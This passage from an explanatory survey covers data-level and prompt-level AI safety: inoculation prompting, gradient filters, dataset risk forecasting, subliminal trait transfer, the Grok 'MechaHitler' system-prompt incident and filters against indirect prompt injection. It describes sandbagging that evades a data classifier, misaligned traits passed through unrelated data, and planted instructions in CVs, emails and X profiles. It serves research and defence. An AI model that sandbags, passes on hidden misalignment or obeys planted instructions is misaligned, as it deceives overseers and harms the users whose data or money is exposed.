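But the production tests left out the inoculation prompt, so the 75–90% figure doesn't measure whether that prompt had become a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning, so the question remains open for the models people use.

### Inoculating only the bad examples

If an inoculation prompt becomes a cue anyway, a developer can try to make the cue as narrow as possible. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this for data in which most examples combine something worth learning with something bad, such as correct financial terminology in reckless advice. Deleting every bad example from such data would leave very little.

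Stratified inoculation prompting starts by picking out a small set of examples that are almost certainly clean. The main experiments used 250 examples, or 5% of the data. The rest get the inoculation prompt, for instance "You give reckless financial advice". The clean examples get a wide range of other system prompts. Some describe a helpful assistant, some ask for careful advice, some tell the model to reject the inoculation prompt, and some are irrelevant remarks, such as that honey keeps for a very long time. The developer then repeats the clean examples about five times each, so that they make up a quarter of the training run.

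The researchers tried this on six combinations of a model, a wanted trait and an unwanted one. The table shows the average strength of the unwanted trait, from 0 to 100, under prompts that don't ask for it. Even an untouched model scores above zero because its normal answers are sometimes a little flattering or careless.

| Unwanted trait | Inoculation on every example | Stratified inoculation | Only the 250 clean examples | Entirely clean data |
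|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 50.7 | 25.3 | 23.6 | 21.2 |
| Writing in capitals | 31.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Poetic style | 21.0 | 14.1 | 18.5 | 17.1 |
| Dangerous sports advice | 62.5 | 31.6 | 40.5 | 30.1 |
| Reckless financial advice | 79.1 | 28.6 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 72.9 | 29.7 | 32.1 | 19.7 |

The fourth column shows what happens if the developer deletes everything suspect. On average, deletion left about as much of the unwanted trait as stratified inoculation did, and for financial advice it left much less. But the models also learned less of the wanted trait. On a scale where 0% is the untouched model and 100% is a model trained on entirely clean data, stratified inoculation achieved 97% of the wanted trait and deletion 56%. Repeating the 250 clean examples to fill the whole training run raised the wanted trait to 91% and left less of the unwanted one, but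 a validity check rejected almost half of the financial model's answers. Keeping the bad data was therefore worthwhile when the good part of it was hard to replace. For reckless financial advice, a cautious developer might still prefer to delete.

The prompts and the repetition both lowered the score. Across the six combinations, it averaged 53 with inoculation on every example. The average fell to 43 when the clean examples got a single helpful-assistant prompt instead, to 35 when they got varied prompts, and to 22 when the researchers also repeated them.

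Dymkiewicz and colleagues also tested for emergent misalignment in the three models trained on harmful advice. The rate fell from 28.5% with ordinary inoculation to 12.6% after financial advice, from 11.0% to 2.1% after sports advice, and from 29.3% to 10.6% after medical advice. The improvement after financial advice is the least certain, because little more than a third of that model's answers were coherent enough to count.

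The method narrows the trigger but doesn't remove it. In the model trained on text in capitals, the exact inoculation prompt produced a score of 90.6, while other requests for capitals produced only 14.0. This fits the reasoning in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean examples without the prompt make the prompt a clearer signal for the bad behaviour. Prompts with similar wording also remain a weakness. Those like "You give thorough financial advice", which differs from the inoculation prompt by one word, produced more harmful advice than other innocent prompts.

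Putting good answers behind the trigger can weaken it. When the researchers kept the inoculation prompt but replaced half of the bad answers under it with clean ones, the unwanted trait under that prompt fell roughly by half. In the experiments by Clarke and colleagues, by contrast, good examples without the trigger had strengthened its link to the bad behavior. A developer who wants to dilute insecure code should therefore probably add secure code in the same format, and not just more friendly chat.

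### How errors in screening affect the method

Stratified inoculation depends on screening to find the clean examples, and the two kinds of screening error do very different amounts of harm. Dymkiewicz and colleagues measured this by swapping answers in their datasets. When 5% of the supposedly clean examples were bad, the average score for the unwanted trait rose from 22.4 to 29.7. That 5% was only 12 or 13 distinct examples, repeated to fill about 60 of the 5,000 places in the training run. With 25% bad, the score was 43.8, and with 50% it was 58.9, slightly worse than inoculating everything.

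The opposite error, flagging clean examples, did almost no harm. The score was 21.7 when 5% of the examples under the inoculation prompt were clean, and 20.1 when 50% were. A wrongly flagged example stays in the training data and only gets an unnecessary instruction, so the developer can set the detector to flag anything doubtful.

The swapped examples were chosen at random, which probably makes the method look better than it is. A real detector is more likely to miss the same subtle kind of bad example repeatedly, and the training would then repeat that kind five times under prompts that tell the model to behave normally.

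## Harmless-looking data that still changes the model

Readers can usually see what is wrong with reckless financial advice or insecure code. Other training data weakens or alters a model even though no single example looks harmful, so a developer who screens its content finds little to flag. The developer can instead measure how each example would change the model, predict the effect of the whole dataset, or check where the data came from.

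### Ordinary examples that weaken refusals

Like the maths problems in *Safety Pretraining*, everyday instructions can weaken a model's refusals when it is fine-tuned on them. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by He and colleagues that traced the problem to a small part of the data. They picked 100 harmless examples whose effect on training resembled that of harmful ones. After fine-tuning on these, attacks on the model succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. The chosen examples included unusually many lists, bullet points and maths questions.

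Reddy and colleagues used this idea to build a filter for Tulu 3, a public instruction dataset with 939,343 examples. The filter, a form of data attribution, compares examples' gradients, which are the changes to the weights that would make each example's answer more likely. Two examples can have similar gradients even if one is about robbing a bank and the other about fractions.

The researchers first needed examples of the behaviour they wanted to avoid, and took 43,469 unsafe answers from a public safety dataset called SafeRLHF. They then had a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, calculate a gradient for every unsafe answer and every Tulu 3 example. Full gradients would take up far too much space, so they used only the last four blocks of the model and compressed each layer's gradient into two lists of 32 numbers, *u* and *v*. The similarity between a Tulu 3 example and an unsafe answer is

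sum over layers of (*u* of the example · *u* of the answer) × (*v* of the example · *v* of the answer)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The researchers grouped the unsafe answers into clusters and scored each Tulu 3 example by its average similarity to the cluster it matched best. Finally, they deleted the 20% of examples with the highest scores and trained new models on the rest. Calculating the gradients for Tulu 3 took about an hour on eight processors.

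The table shows how often an automated attack succeeded against the resulting models. The attack adds a string of characters to each harmful request. The judge in the fourth column is a language model that scored each example for harm on the 0–5 scale from *Safety Pretraining*. Each figure is an average of three training runs.

| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Random 20% removed | Judge's 20% removed | Gradient filter's 20% removed |
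|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

For the three smallest models, random removal didn't help, so the improvement must come from which examples the filter chose. The result for the 8-billion-parameter model is less clear, because random removal produced 2 of the 4.7 points of improvement. The filter also lowered the success rate of another attack, which builds up to the harmful request over several turns, by 3 to 7 points in all four models.

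The filtered models refused harmless requests that sound harmful about as often as the unfiltered models did, so they didn't become safer by refusing everything. The unfiltered models already refused between half and 71% of these requests. Scores for general knowledge, maths and coding mostly stayed close to those of the unfiltered models.

### Why removing more can make a model less safe

The developer chooses how many examples a ranking filter removes, because the ranking doesn't determine how many are bad. Reddy and colleagues tried five of these removal budgets on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

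| Share of data removed | Attack success, judge's picks | Attack success, gradient filter's picks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

Raising the share of examples deleted from 20% to 40% removed about 188,000 more and eliminated the gradient filter's entire improvement. On balance, those examples must have been making the model safer. Reddy and colleagues suggest that once a filter has removed the examples that weaken safety, it starts deleting ones that support safety.

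The examples that the gradient filter removed at a 20% budget make this plausible. Tulu 3 includes two subsets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, that teach a model how to respond to harmful requests, and the filter deleted about 40% of each. One deleted example paired a request about illegal pornography with a one-sentence refusal. A refusal concerns the same subject as an unsafe answer, which may be why their gradients were similar, though the researchers didn't test this. A larger budget would probably remove more of these refusals.

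The judge seems to have run out of suspicious examples much sooner. It gave only whole-number scores, so many examples tied, and the researchers broke ties at random. With a budget of 20%, the judge's filter removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of seven subsets on subjects such as maths, coding and tables. The researchers take the similar rates for maths as a sign that the judge responds only to surface content. A simpler explanation may be that the judge gave nearly everything in those subsets a 0, so the examples removed from them were mostly chosen at random. In that case, the judge flagged only about 5% of Tulu 3, and the other three-quarters of the filter's deletions were random.

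The judge's best result, at 10%, is also uncertain. It was three points better than no filtering, and each figure has a standard error of 1.5 points.

A developer has to train and test models at several budgets to find a sensible one, and should confirm the choice with an attack that wasn't used to make it. The best budget for one small Llama model may be wrong for other models or datasets. The released tool can filter chosen subsets, so a developer could protect the refusal examples and test whether a larger budget still does harm. Reddy and colleagues don't report trying this.

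### What training effect can and cannot reveal

Some of the deleted examples look harmless. In one, a user says "hi" and the assistant offers to help. In one maths subset, the deleted examples were 1.71 times as likely to contain a Python error message, typically from a failed first attempt to run code. The filter also tended to delete simple requests to write a Python function and arithmetic word problems, while keeping problems with more elaborate algebra.

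Reddy and colleagues suggest that short, direct answers may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance. They stress that this is only a pattern in what the filter selected. Someone could test it by deleting only the examples with Python errors, retraining, and measuring whether attacks succeed less often.

The method also has trouble with data whose harmful effect is less direct. The researchers tested whether it could distinguish the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment from matching secure code. They took harmful answers from models already trained on the insecure code and compared gradients. In a misaligned Mistral model, a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In a misaligned Qwen model, it scored higher 60.4% of the time.

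But with gradients from the original models, before the insecure-code training, the figures fell to 43.1% and 55.2%. So the method could help a developer trace the problem after training a bad model, but it would have given little warning beforehand. It worked better on Tulu 3, perhaps because ordinary compliance is more directly linked to unsafe compliance.

*DataShield* (2026), which addresses the same problem, describes filters that use signals other than gradients. Some compare how well the model predicts safe answers with how well it predicts the training examples. Others look for harmless examples whose internal representations resemble those of malicious ones. All of these methods need some reference for safe or unsafe behaviour, so they may miss a kind of failure that the reference doesn't cover.

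### Forecasting what a dataset will do

A developer may want a warning about many kinds of failure before choosing what to look for. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets the task of predicting which failures will become more common if someone fine-tunes a given model on a given dataset. It covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failures, including flattery, deception and cheating on tasks.

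Chen and colleagues measured each failure with 200 multiple-choice questions that each had one misaligned answer. They counted a failure as emerging if fine-tuning made the model choose those answers significantly more often, and if the increase was larger than harmless fine-tuning typically causes. To make the test realistic, they held back the five most capable models and some of the datasets, so the system had to forecast how stronger models would respond to unfamiliar data.

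Leading language models were poor at predicting these failures when asked directly. Given one case in which a failure emerged and one in which it didn't, the best model assigned the higher risk to the right case 65% of the time. The researchers' own system scored 80%. It uses GPT-5 to sample the dataset and write a report on any corrupting patterns. A model then reads the report and scores how strongly the data pushes towards each failure and how broadly it pushes towards misbehaviour in general. Finally, a statistical formula combines those scores with how often the failure usually emerges and how often the target model already shows it.

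Much of that accuracy comes from knowing that some failures are more common than others. Predicting from only the usual frequency of each failure scores 71%. But that frequency is the same for every dataset, so a developer can't use it to judge which of two datasets is more likely to cause flattery. On comparisons within a single failure, this baseline does no better than guessing, while the full system scores 79%. The system is much less informative about differences between models, and Chen and colleagues describe it as mostly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is.

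They also used the forecasts to clean data in rounds. In each round, the system summarises the data, forecasts the risk of every failure and flags any failure whose risk is above its normal level. A classifier then reads each row along with the forecast and deletes the row only if it clearly shows a flagged behaviour. The rounds continue until no risk is above normal.

### The blind spot for sandbagging

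To test the classifier, Chen and colleagues mixed 500 harmless rows with 250 rows of flattering business advice and 250 in which an assistant sandbagged (deliberately performed worse than it could) on programming tasks. Without the forecast, the classifier caught 2% of the sandbagging rows. This was partly because its instructions listed signs of flattery and false confidence, and neutral instructions raised the figure to 9%. Adding the forecast raised it to 21%, which still left almost 200 of the 250 sandbagging rows in the data.

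A sandbagged answer can look like an honest but mediocre one. A reader would have to know that the assistant could have done better to recognise it, and the row may contain no evidence of that. Rerunning the difficult tasks with a capable model and comparing the answers might help, but the study didn't test this.

The researchers then cleaned 1,000 rows of UltraChat, a real collection of conversations. All 1,000 had passed OpenAI's check for fine-tuning data, but the researchers' system deleted 244 of them. The table shows how much fine-tuning increased the rate of misaligned choices, averaged over 15 failures.

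| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based filtering | 244 random rows deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 points | 0.92 points | 4.08 points |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 points | 1.04 points | 1.71 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 points | 1.17 points | 0.73 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.02 points or less | 0.02 points or less | 0.02 points or less |

Filtering reduced misalignment in the smallest model, while deleting random rows doubled it. For GPT-4.1, random deletion worked better than the filter, and Chen and colleagues have not tested an explanation. Except in the smallest model, the improvements were under half a point, which they consider too small to matter. When they added 100 flattering rows to 900 ordinary ones, filtering reduced misalignment by 26% in one model and 59% in another, so the results on the original data may be weak partly because it contained little to remove.

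Filtering also showed no clear benefit in conversation. The researchers had another AI model hold conversations of up to 30 turns with versions of GPT-4.1, then had a judge rate how concerning the behaviour was from 1 to 10. The average was 2.95 without filtering and 2.91 with it, well within the margin of error. A high forecast is therefore a good reason to examine a dataset more closely, but a weak reason to trust an automatic choice of which rows to delete.

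### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Sometimes there may be no bad rows to find. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model by training on text unrelated to the trait. According to the summary in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), the researchers used a system prompt to tell the teacher that it loved owls, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that mentioned the trait and fine-tuned a student on the remaining numbers. The student then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

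Besides a teacher with a harmless fondness for owls, Cloud and colleagues used one that was broadly misaligned. Its students became misaligned too, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with bad associations. In *Homeopathic Learning*, a habit of speaking German similarly passed through lists of numbers.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem, proved by Cloud and colleagues, that helps explain this. If teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's output, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. Real fine-tuning takes many larger steps, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the student will pick up a particular trait, and in practice many traits don't transfer.

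Numbers are an unusual kind of training data, so Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences. They gave the teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, a system prompt expressing love for an animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. They used a judging model to discard any paraphrase that didn't closely match the original meaning, and a word filter to remove references to the animal. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the paraphrases, and a control copy on paraphrases from a teacher with no system prompt.

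The student of the dolphin-loving teacher named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the comparison model. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles and only two or three points for elephants and wolves. The result for owls could have been due to chance.

The researchers also had the teachers paraphrase insults to their favourite animals, including a claim that dolphins are vicious bullies. This barely changed the result, with a gain of 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. A second judge marked fewer than 0.5% of the paraphrases as softening or reversing an insult. No human checked a full sample, so subtle differences in meaning remain possible. The study also covers only one small model and its preferences for animals.

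A model that rewrites suspicious text may therefore pass on its own traits even when every rewrite is faithful. Paraphrasing existing teacher data isn't a reliable cure either. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) paraphrased the prompts in teacher data, and student models still acquired the teacher's trait in many tests.

### One direction inside the model

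*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how numbers can convey a love of cats. While a model processes text, each layer passes on a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged a model's activations with a cat-loving system prompt, then subtracted the average with a neutral one. Adding the resulting direction to the activations, which is known as steering, makes the model behave much as it would with the cat-loving prompt.

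This direction in activation space makes the teacher talk about cats, but it also slightly affects everything else the teacher writes, including which numbers it picks. A filter can remove the mentions of cats but not those small effects. A student trained to predict the teacher's numbers can do so partly by shifting its own activations in the same direction, which then affects its answers about animals too.

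Blank and colleagues found that the direction explains much of the effect, but not all of it. When they kept the teacher's cat prompt but removed the direction from its activations, students trained on its numbers picked up almost none of the preference. When they removed the prompt and added the direction, students did pick it up. In a trained student, undoing the shift along the direction it had learned removed more than half of the trait.

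The account also helps predict which traits will spread. Adding the direction for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs didn't change a model's favourite animal, and students didn't acquire those preferences from the numbers either. It may also explain why traits rarely pass between unrelated models, since a direction's side effects differ between models.

In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the preference transferred when the researchers used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, but not when they adjusted all the weights. This is somewhat reassuring, although many developers use LoRA.

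If a trait has a direction, a developer could in principle search for data that pushes a model in that direction. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) found that the gradients of data from a steered teacher correlate with the direction used to steer it. Such a search would resemble the Tulu 3 filter, but it requires the direction, and a developer who doesn't suspect the trait won't have it.

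### Limiting or finding an unknown trait

A developer can also limit how far training changes the model. Yanagisawa and colleagues penalised the student model for departing from its original predictions, strongly at first and then less and less. They tested this on students learning maths from teacher models that favoured a particular animal. Across five models, ordinary training raised the average probability of naming the animal by 3.32 percentage points, and the penalty reduced this rise to 0.85. The students still gained 22.2 points on a maths test, compared with 23.0 without the penalty. The effect varied a good deal, and one Llama model lost 7.3 points of its maths gain. The penalty worked better early in training than late.

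Liu, Dong and Fan (2026) tested another control on training in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* and lowered the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%. A model that still gives malicious answers at the lower rate isn't safe to release.

Egan and colleagues tried to identify a trait without knowing in advance what it was. They assumed that the trait is present to about the same degree in all of a teacher's output, while the useful skills in that output vary from task to task. They fine-tuned copies of one model, each on a different dataset from the same teacher, and looked for a change to the weights that was consistent across the copies.

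Suppose, with invented figures, that four datasets move the model by 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 in the direction of the trait, and by 8, 1, 5 and 2 in the direction of better maths. The average movement is larger for maths, at 4 compared with 1. But the variance is 7.5 for maths and only 0.005 for the trait. Dividing each average by its variance gives

maths: 4 ÷ 7.5 ≈ 0.5

trait: 1 ÷ 0.005 = 200

so the trait now stands out. The full method does this for all directions at once and takes account of correlations between them. The developer can then exaggerate the resulting change and see what the model starts to talk about. In tests with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this revealed the teacher's favourite animal, and removing the change suppressed the preference with almost no effect on the tasks.

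The method always returns some direction, even when there is no hidden trait, so somebody has to interpret the result. The method would also miss a trait that appears only in some of the teacher's output. Egan and colleagues have tested it only on animal preferences.

### Changing the source instead of the items

The paraphrase study points to a simpler remedy. Both teachers rewrote the same sentences under the same instructions, but training on the insults as paraphrased by the teacher without a system prompt didn't significantly increase students' preference for dolphins or eagles. The original sentences weren't the problem, so a developer could have kept them, discarded every paraphrase by the teacher prompted to love animals, and had a clean model write new ones.

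Deleting selected paraphrases would be much harder. Some researchers have traced the effect to a few tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written differently, and students learn less of the trait if training skips those tokens. But Egan and colleagues point out that finding these tokens requires knowing the trait. A developer who knows only that the teacher was misaligned has reason to distrust everything it wrote, but no good way to choose which items to delete.

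Gisler and colleagues therefore suggest tracking where data came from and testing the teacher model that generated it. The records that China's companion standard requires for AI-generated training data would let a developer find all the data that came from a suspect model. Testing the teacher works only if the test covers the trait, but it lets the developer examine the teacher directly instead of looking for its influence in lists of numbers.

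Choosing a teacher built on a different base model should also help. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), subliminal learning doesn't appear when teacher and student come from different base models. But this can't be relied on against a deliberate attack. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report that a planted preference survived all eleven data-level defences they tested, whichever models wrote the data and trained on it.

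Dropping a source is most justified when the reason for suspicion applies to everything it produced, such as when the teacher turns out to be misaligned. A high flag rate is a weaker reason to drop it. In Tulu 3, the gradient filter flagged WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix at some of the highest rates, so a developer who dropped the most-flagged sources would have deleted much of the data that teaches a model to refuse.

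## Faulty system prompts and hostile retrieved text

Unlike dropping a bad training source, changing prompt data takes effect with the next answer, costs almost nothing and is easy to undo. Lucas Hansen of the non-profit CivAI made the point about speed in Fortune (2025) when discussing Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

A prompt can shift a model's behaviour considerably, but only up to a point. By 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had pushed Grok's answers to the political right on more than half of the questions in a New York Times test, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Most of the changes came from small edits to the prompt. Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion and discrimination.

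The same speed means a faulty prompt reaches every user at once. Developers also don't write everything in the prompt, since a model that searches the web or opens an email reads text by strangers, some of whom may be hostile. Grok has had problems with both faulty system prompts and hostile retrieved text.

### Grok's sixteen hours

The chatbot Grok replies publicly on the social network X when users type "@grok" in a post. On 8 July 2025, it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). In some cases, nobody had asked for such content.

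xAI published an explanation a few days later, which the web page *groks instructies* reproduces. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the software around the model added a set of old, discarded instructions to Grok's prompt. The language model itself hadn't changed. xAI noticed the bad replies the next morning and switched the bot off at about 3:13 p.m., so the faulty prompt was live for 16 hours. xAI says that the fault affected none of its other services.

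The update added eleven instructions, several of them routine, such as to reply in the language of the post, leave out links and admit when guessing. xAI ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the cause (an ablation removes one part of a system to see what changes) and blamed three lines. One was an instruction to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another was to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply. The third was to reply like a human and be engaging, without repeating the post.

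According to xAI, these lines made Grok put engagement ahead of its core values and reinforce whatever users had already brought to the conversation, including hate speech. This explanation is plausible for replies in threads that were already hateful, but it accounts less well for cases where Grok brought up Nazis by itself.

### Testing a prompt by deletion

To test a prompt by deletion, a developer collects the posts that led to bad replies and generates many new replies to each with the full prompt. The developer then deletes one line, generates the replies again and compares the failure rates. If the rate falls, the deleted line contributed to the problem.

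Two lines in a system prompt can be harmless separately but harmful together. Suppose, with invented figures, that Grok is replying in a thread full of slurs. With only the line about reflecting the tone, 1% of its replies are hateful, because its safety training mostly prevents them. With only the line about not being afraid to offend, the rate is also 1%, because nothing pushes the model towards slurs in particular. With both lines, the first pushes the model towards slurs and the second permits them, so the rate rises to 30%. A developer who tested each line separately before release would have seen little wrong with either. Deleting one line at a time from the full prompt would expose both, because removing either brings the rate back down to 1%.

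Deleting lines one at a time won't reveal the cause when two lines do the same damage. If the request to sound like a human participant also leads the model to copy the thread's tone, deleting either that request or the line about tone will change little, because the other line is still there. The developer will see their effect only by deleting both together.

With eleven added lines, there are 2,047 ways to delete one or more, including 11 single deletions and 55 pairs. Few developers would test them all. A more practical method is to delete half the lines, see whether the failure stops, and then narrow the search by putting lines back. Developers also need to sample many replies from each version because, as with the goblins, a small batch can easily miss a rare failure.

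The choice of test posts matters just as much. The instruction to reflect a post's tone produces friendly replies to friendly posts, so it would have passed a test on ordinary conversation. xAI says it normally tests Grok's prompt and tools against the range of personalities found on X before a release, but it doesn't say whether the old instructions went through those tests.

xAI's explanation also gives no failure rate for any version of the prompt. It is therefore unclear whether all three lines were needed to cause the failure, or whether one of them did most of the harm.

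### What xAI removed and how it checked

xAI deleted all eleven added instructions and not just the three it blamed. This was reasonable, as it had already discarded the whole set once and lost nothing it wanted to keep. It also removed the old code that had let them in. To check the repair, xAI tested the complete system again and simulated the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies. It added monitoring and new checks before release, and promised to publish the new system prompt.

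Replaying the old threads, the obvious first test, shows only that the known failures have stopped. A better check would also include hostile threads that the engineers hadn't used to find the three lines. xAI published no results from its tests, so outsiders can't tell how many threads it replayed or whether any still triggered bad replies.

Publishing the prompt doesn't fully solve the problem either. Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* reports that xAI began publishing Grok's prompt in May 2025, after what it called an unauthorised change led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa. The July instructions came from code that added text to the prompt, so a reviewer who read only the approved prompt could have missed them. A developer should record the complete text that the model receives and compare it with the version that passed the tests.

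Engadget reports that people also noticed xAI had deleted a recently added line from the public prompt after the episode. Because the two changes came at around the same time, only xAI's unpublished experiments could show which one improved Grok's behaviour.

Some outside experts told PolitiFact that Grok's training and the material it draws on had probably played a role along with the prompt, and one pointed out that Grok had partly trained on posts from X. This is consistent with xAI's account, since a prompt can bring out only what a model is able to produce. But deleting the lines from the prompt left some of the possible causes in place.

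A later test suggests that removing a bad prompt didn't make Grok good at handling antisemitic material. Between August and October 2025, the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, tested six leading models in more than 25,000 chats. Models earned the highest marks for telling the user that a request was harmful and explaining why. Grok came last with 21 points out of 100, while the best model, Anthropic's Claude, scored 80, according to Babel's *Дослідження*, a Ukrainian news report. The test can't show whether the repair worked, because it had no score for Grok before July and because failing to challenge antisemitic material is a different fault from producing it unasked.

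### How the failure came back

Within a week of the incident, the name "MechaHitler" came up again, this time through retrieved text rather than the system prompt. When users asked the new Grok 4 model for its surname, it didn't have one, so it searched the web and found the viral meme about its own earlier posts. xAI said this led to "undesirable results", as the programmer Willison (2025) recorded on his blog. Deleting the faulty instructions couldn't solve this problem, because xAI had no way to remove what others had written about the incident online.

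xAI responded by adding new instructions. These told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity, behaviour or preferences, and to avoid searching for them. xAI later added the words "even when asked", so the first version had apparently left a gap. Like OpenAI's line about goblins, this fix suppresses a failure and leaves its source where it was. It also depends on the model following the instruction every time.

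In November 2025, Grok claimed in a French post that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for "disinfection", a common claim among Holocaust deniers. *France investigates Elon Musk's Grok chatbot over Holocaust denial claims* (Adamson, 2025) reports that the French authorities were soon investigating. Grok later posted that the claim was wrong and cited the historical evidence, according to DW. In March 2026, Reuters, citing Sky News, reported that X was looking into "racist and offensive" posts that Grok had written in response to users' prompts (*X probes offensive posts by xAI's Grok chatbot, Sky News reports*, 2026). These reports do not connect the later posts to the July instructions, and similar failures can have different causes.

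In August 2026, users wrote a false accusation against Musk and a call for his assassination in their X profiles, then asked Grok to repeat the profile text, which it did in public replies. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* reports that Grok's explanation was a "prompt-injection glitch". A chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, and xAI had made no formal statement. X removed the posts and some of the accounts.

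### Instructions planted in documents

In an indirect prompt injection, someone plants an instruction in a web page, email or other document, hoping that an AI system will read and obey it. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employer who asks only for a summary of a job applicant's strengths and weaknesses, but the applicant's CV contains an instruction to call the applicant the best fit for the position. The instruction can be in white text on a white background, so the employer may never see it.

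The danger grows when the model is an agent with access to a mailbox or a bank account. An instruction planted in an email could lead to a payment or a leak of private data. Scanning what users type, as Chinese rules require, wouldn't stop this, because the instruction comes from somebody else.

A developer who suspects a document can block it, remove the suspect passage, rewrite the document as plain facts, or keep it and limit what the agent may do after reading it. Blocking the CV would reject the whole application over one sentence, and if the flag was wrong, the applicant would lose a chance at the job.

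False alarms add up quickly because an agent may read many documents for one task. If a detector wrongly blocks 1% of harmless documents and a task involves 20 of them, the chance that at least one false alarm stops the task is

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

Stripping has the advantage that a false alarm costs some words and the agent can carry on.

### Blocking compared with stripping

*CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on AgentDojo, a test set with 97 ordinary tasks, such as managing email and booking travel, and 629 attack cases. The paper's filter, also called CommandSans, deletes every token in a document that it labels as part of an instruction to an AI system. It doesn't judge whether the instruction is malicious. The researchers argue that it can remove harmless instructions too, because data shouldn't contain any commands to the AI system.

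To train the filter, the researchers had GPT-4 mark only the instructions addressed to an AI in 4,000 ordinary examples from two public datasets. In one illustration, an email asks its human recipient to post some documents and make a payment. That request stays unmarked, but a note in the same email telling the recipient's email assistant to forward bank statements is marked. When the researchers checked samples of 100, GPT-4 had labelled less than 5% wrongly on average. They also trained a second version of the filter with 5,431 additional examples that contained planted instructions.

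The filter is a small model with 279 million parameters, and the researchers chose it partly because it can't follow instructions. A more capable model might obey the hostile text it was meant to filter.

The table gives the results for an agent running on GPT-4o.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1% | 46.9% | 34.7% |
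| Stop the agent if a detector finds an attack | 7.2% | 7.8% | 0% |
| Strip passages that look malicious | 79.4% | 54.0% | 21.9% |
| Strip all instructions to AI (CommandSans) | 74.2% | 63.0% | 5.8% |
| CommandSans, with planted instructions in its training data | 77.3% | 63.8% | 3.5% |

Blocking prevented every attack, but even with no attack, the agent completed only 7 of the 97 tasks, compared with 67 when it had no defence. The detector must have raised many false alarms, and blocking would do better with a detector that raised fewer.

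A similar filter trained to recognise malicious passages worked much less well than one trained to recognise any instruction to an AI, which supports the decision not to judge intent. CommandSans also helped with stronger models. Its second version cut the attack success rate from 5.0% to 0.7% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and from 16.0% to 0.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

With no attack, GPT-4o completed eight more tasks with this version than without it, while Claude completed four fewer. Differences this small could be due to chance, so the test doesn't show that stripping helps or harms ordinary work. On another test set, BIPIA, the filter helped less with code and tables, which are unlike most of its training data.

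### Two filters that use the context

Some harmless text looks like an instruction. For example, AgentDojo includes an email listing things to do that week, which an assistant may need to answer a question. Wang and colleagues designed DataFilter to keep such text. This language model receives the user's request and the document, then writes out the document without the planted instructions. They trained it on pairs of documents and cleaned versions, where only some of the documents contained simulated attacks. The request helps it distinguish a relevant to-do list from a command unrelated to the user's task.

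DataFilter lowered the average attack success rate across three test sets from over 40% to 2.2%, counting only the most successful attack on each. The agents' scores for useful work fell by about one percentage point, averaged over two test sets. Results against a fixed collection of attacks tend to overstate how well a defence will protect a real system, and Wang and colleagues accept that the most sophisticated attackers could still defeat DataFilter.

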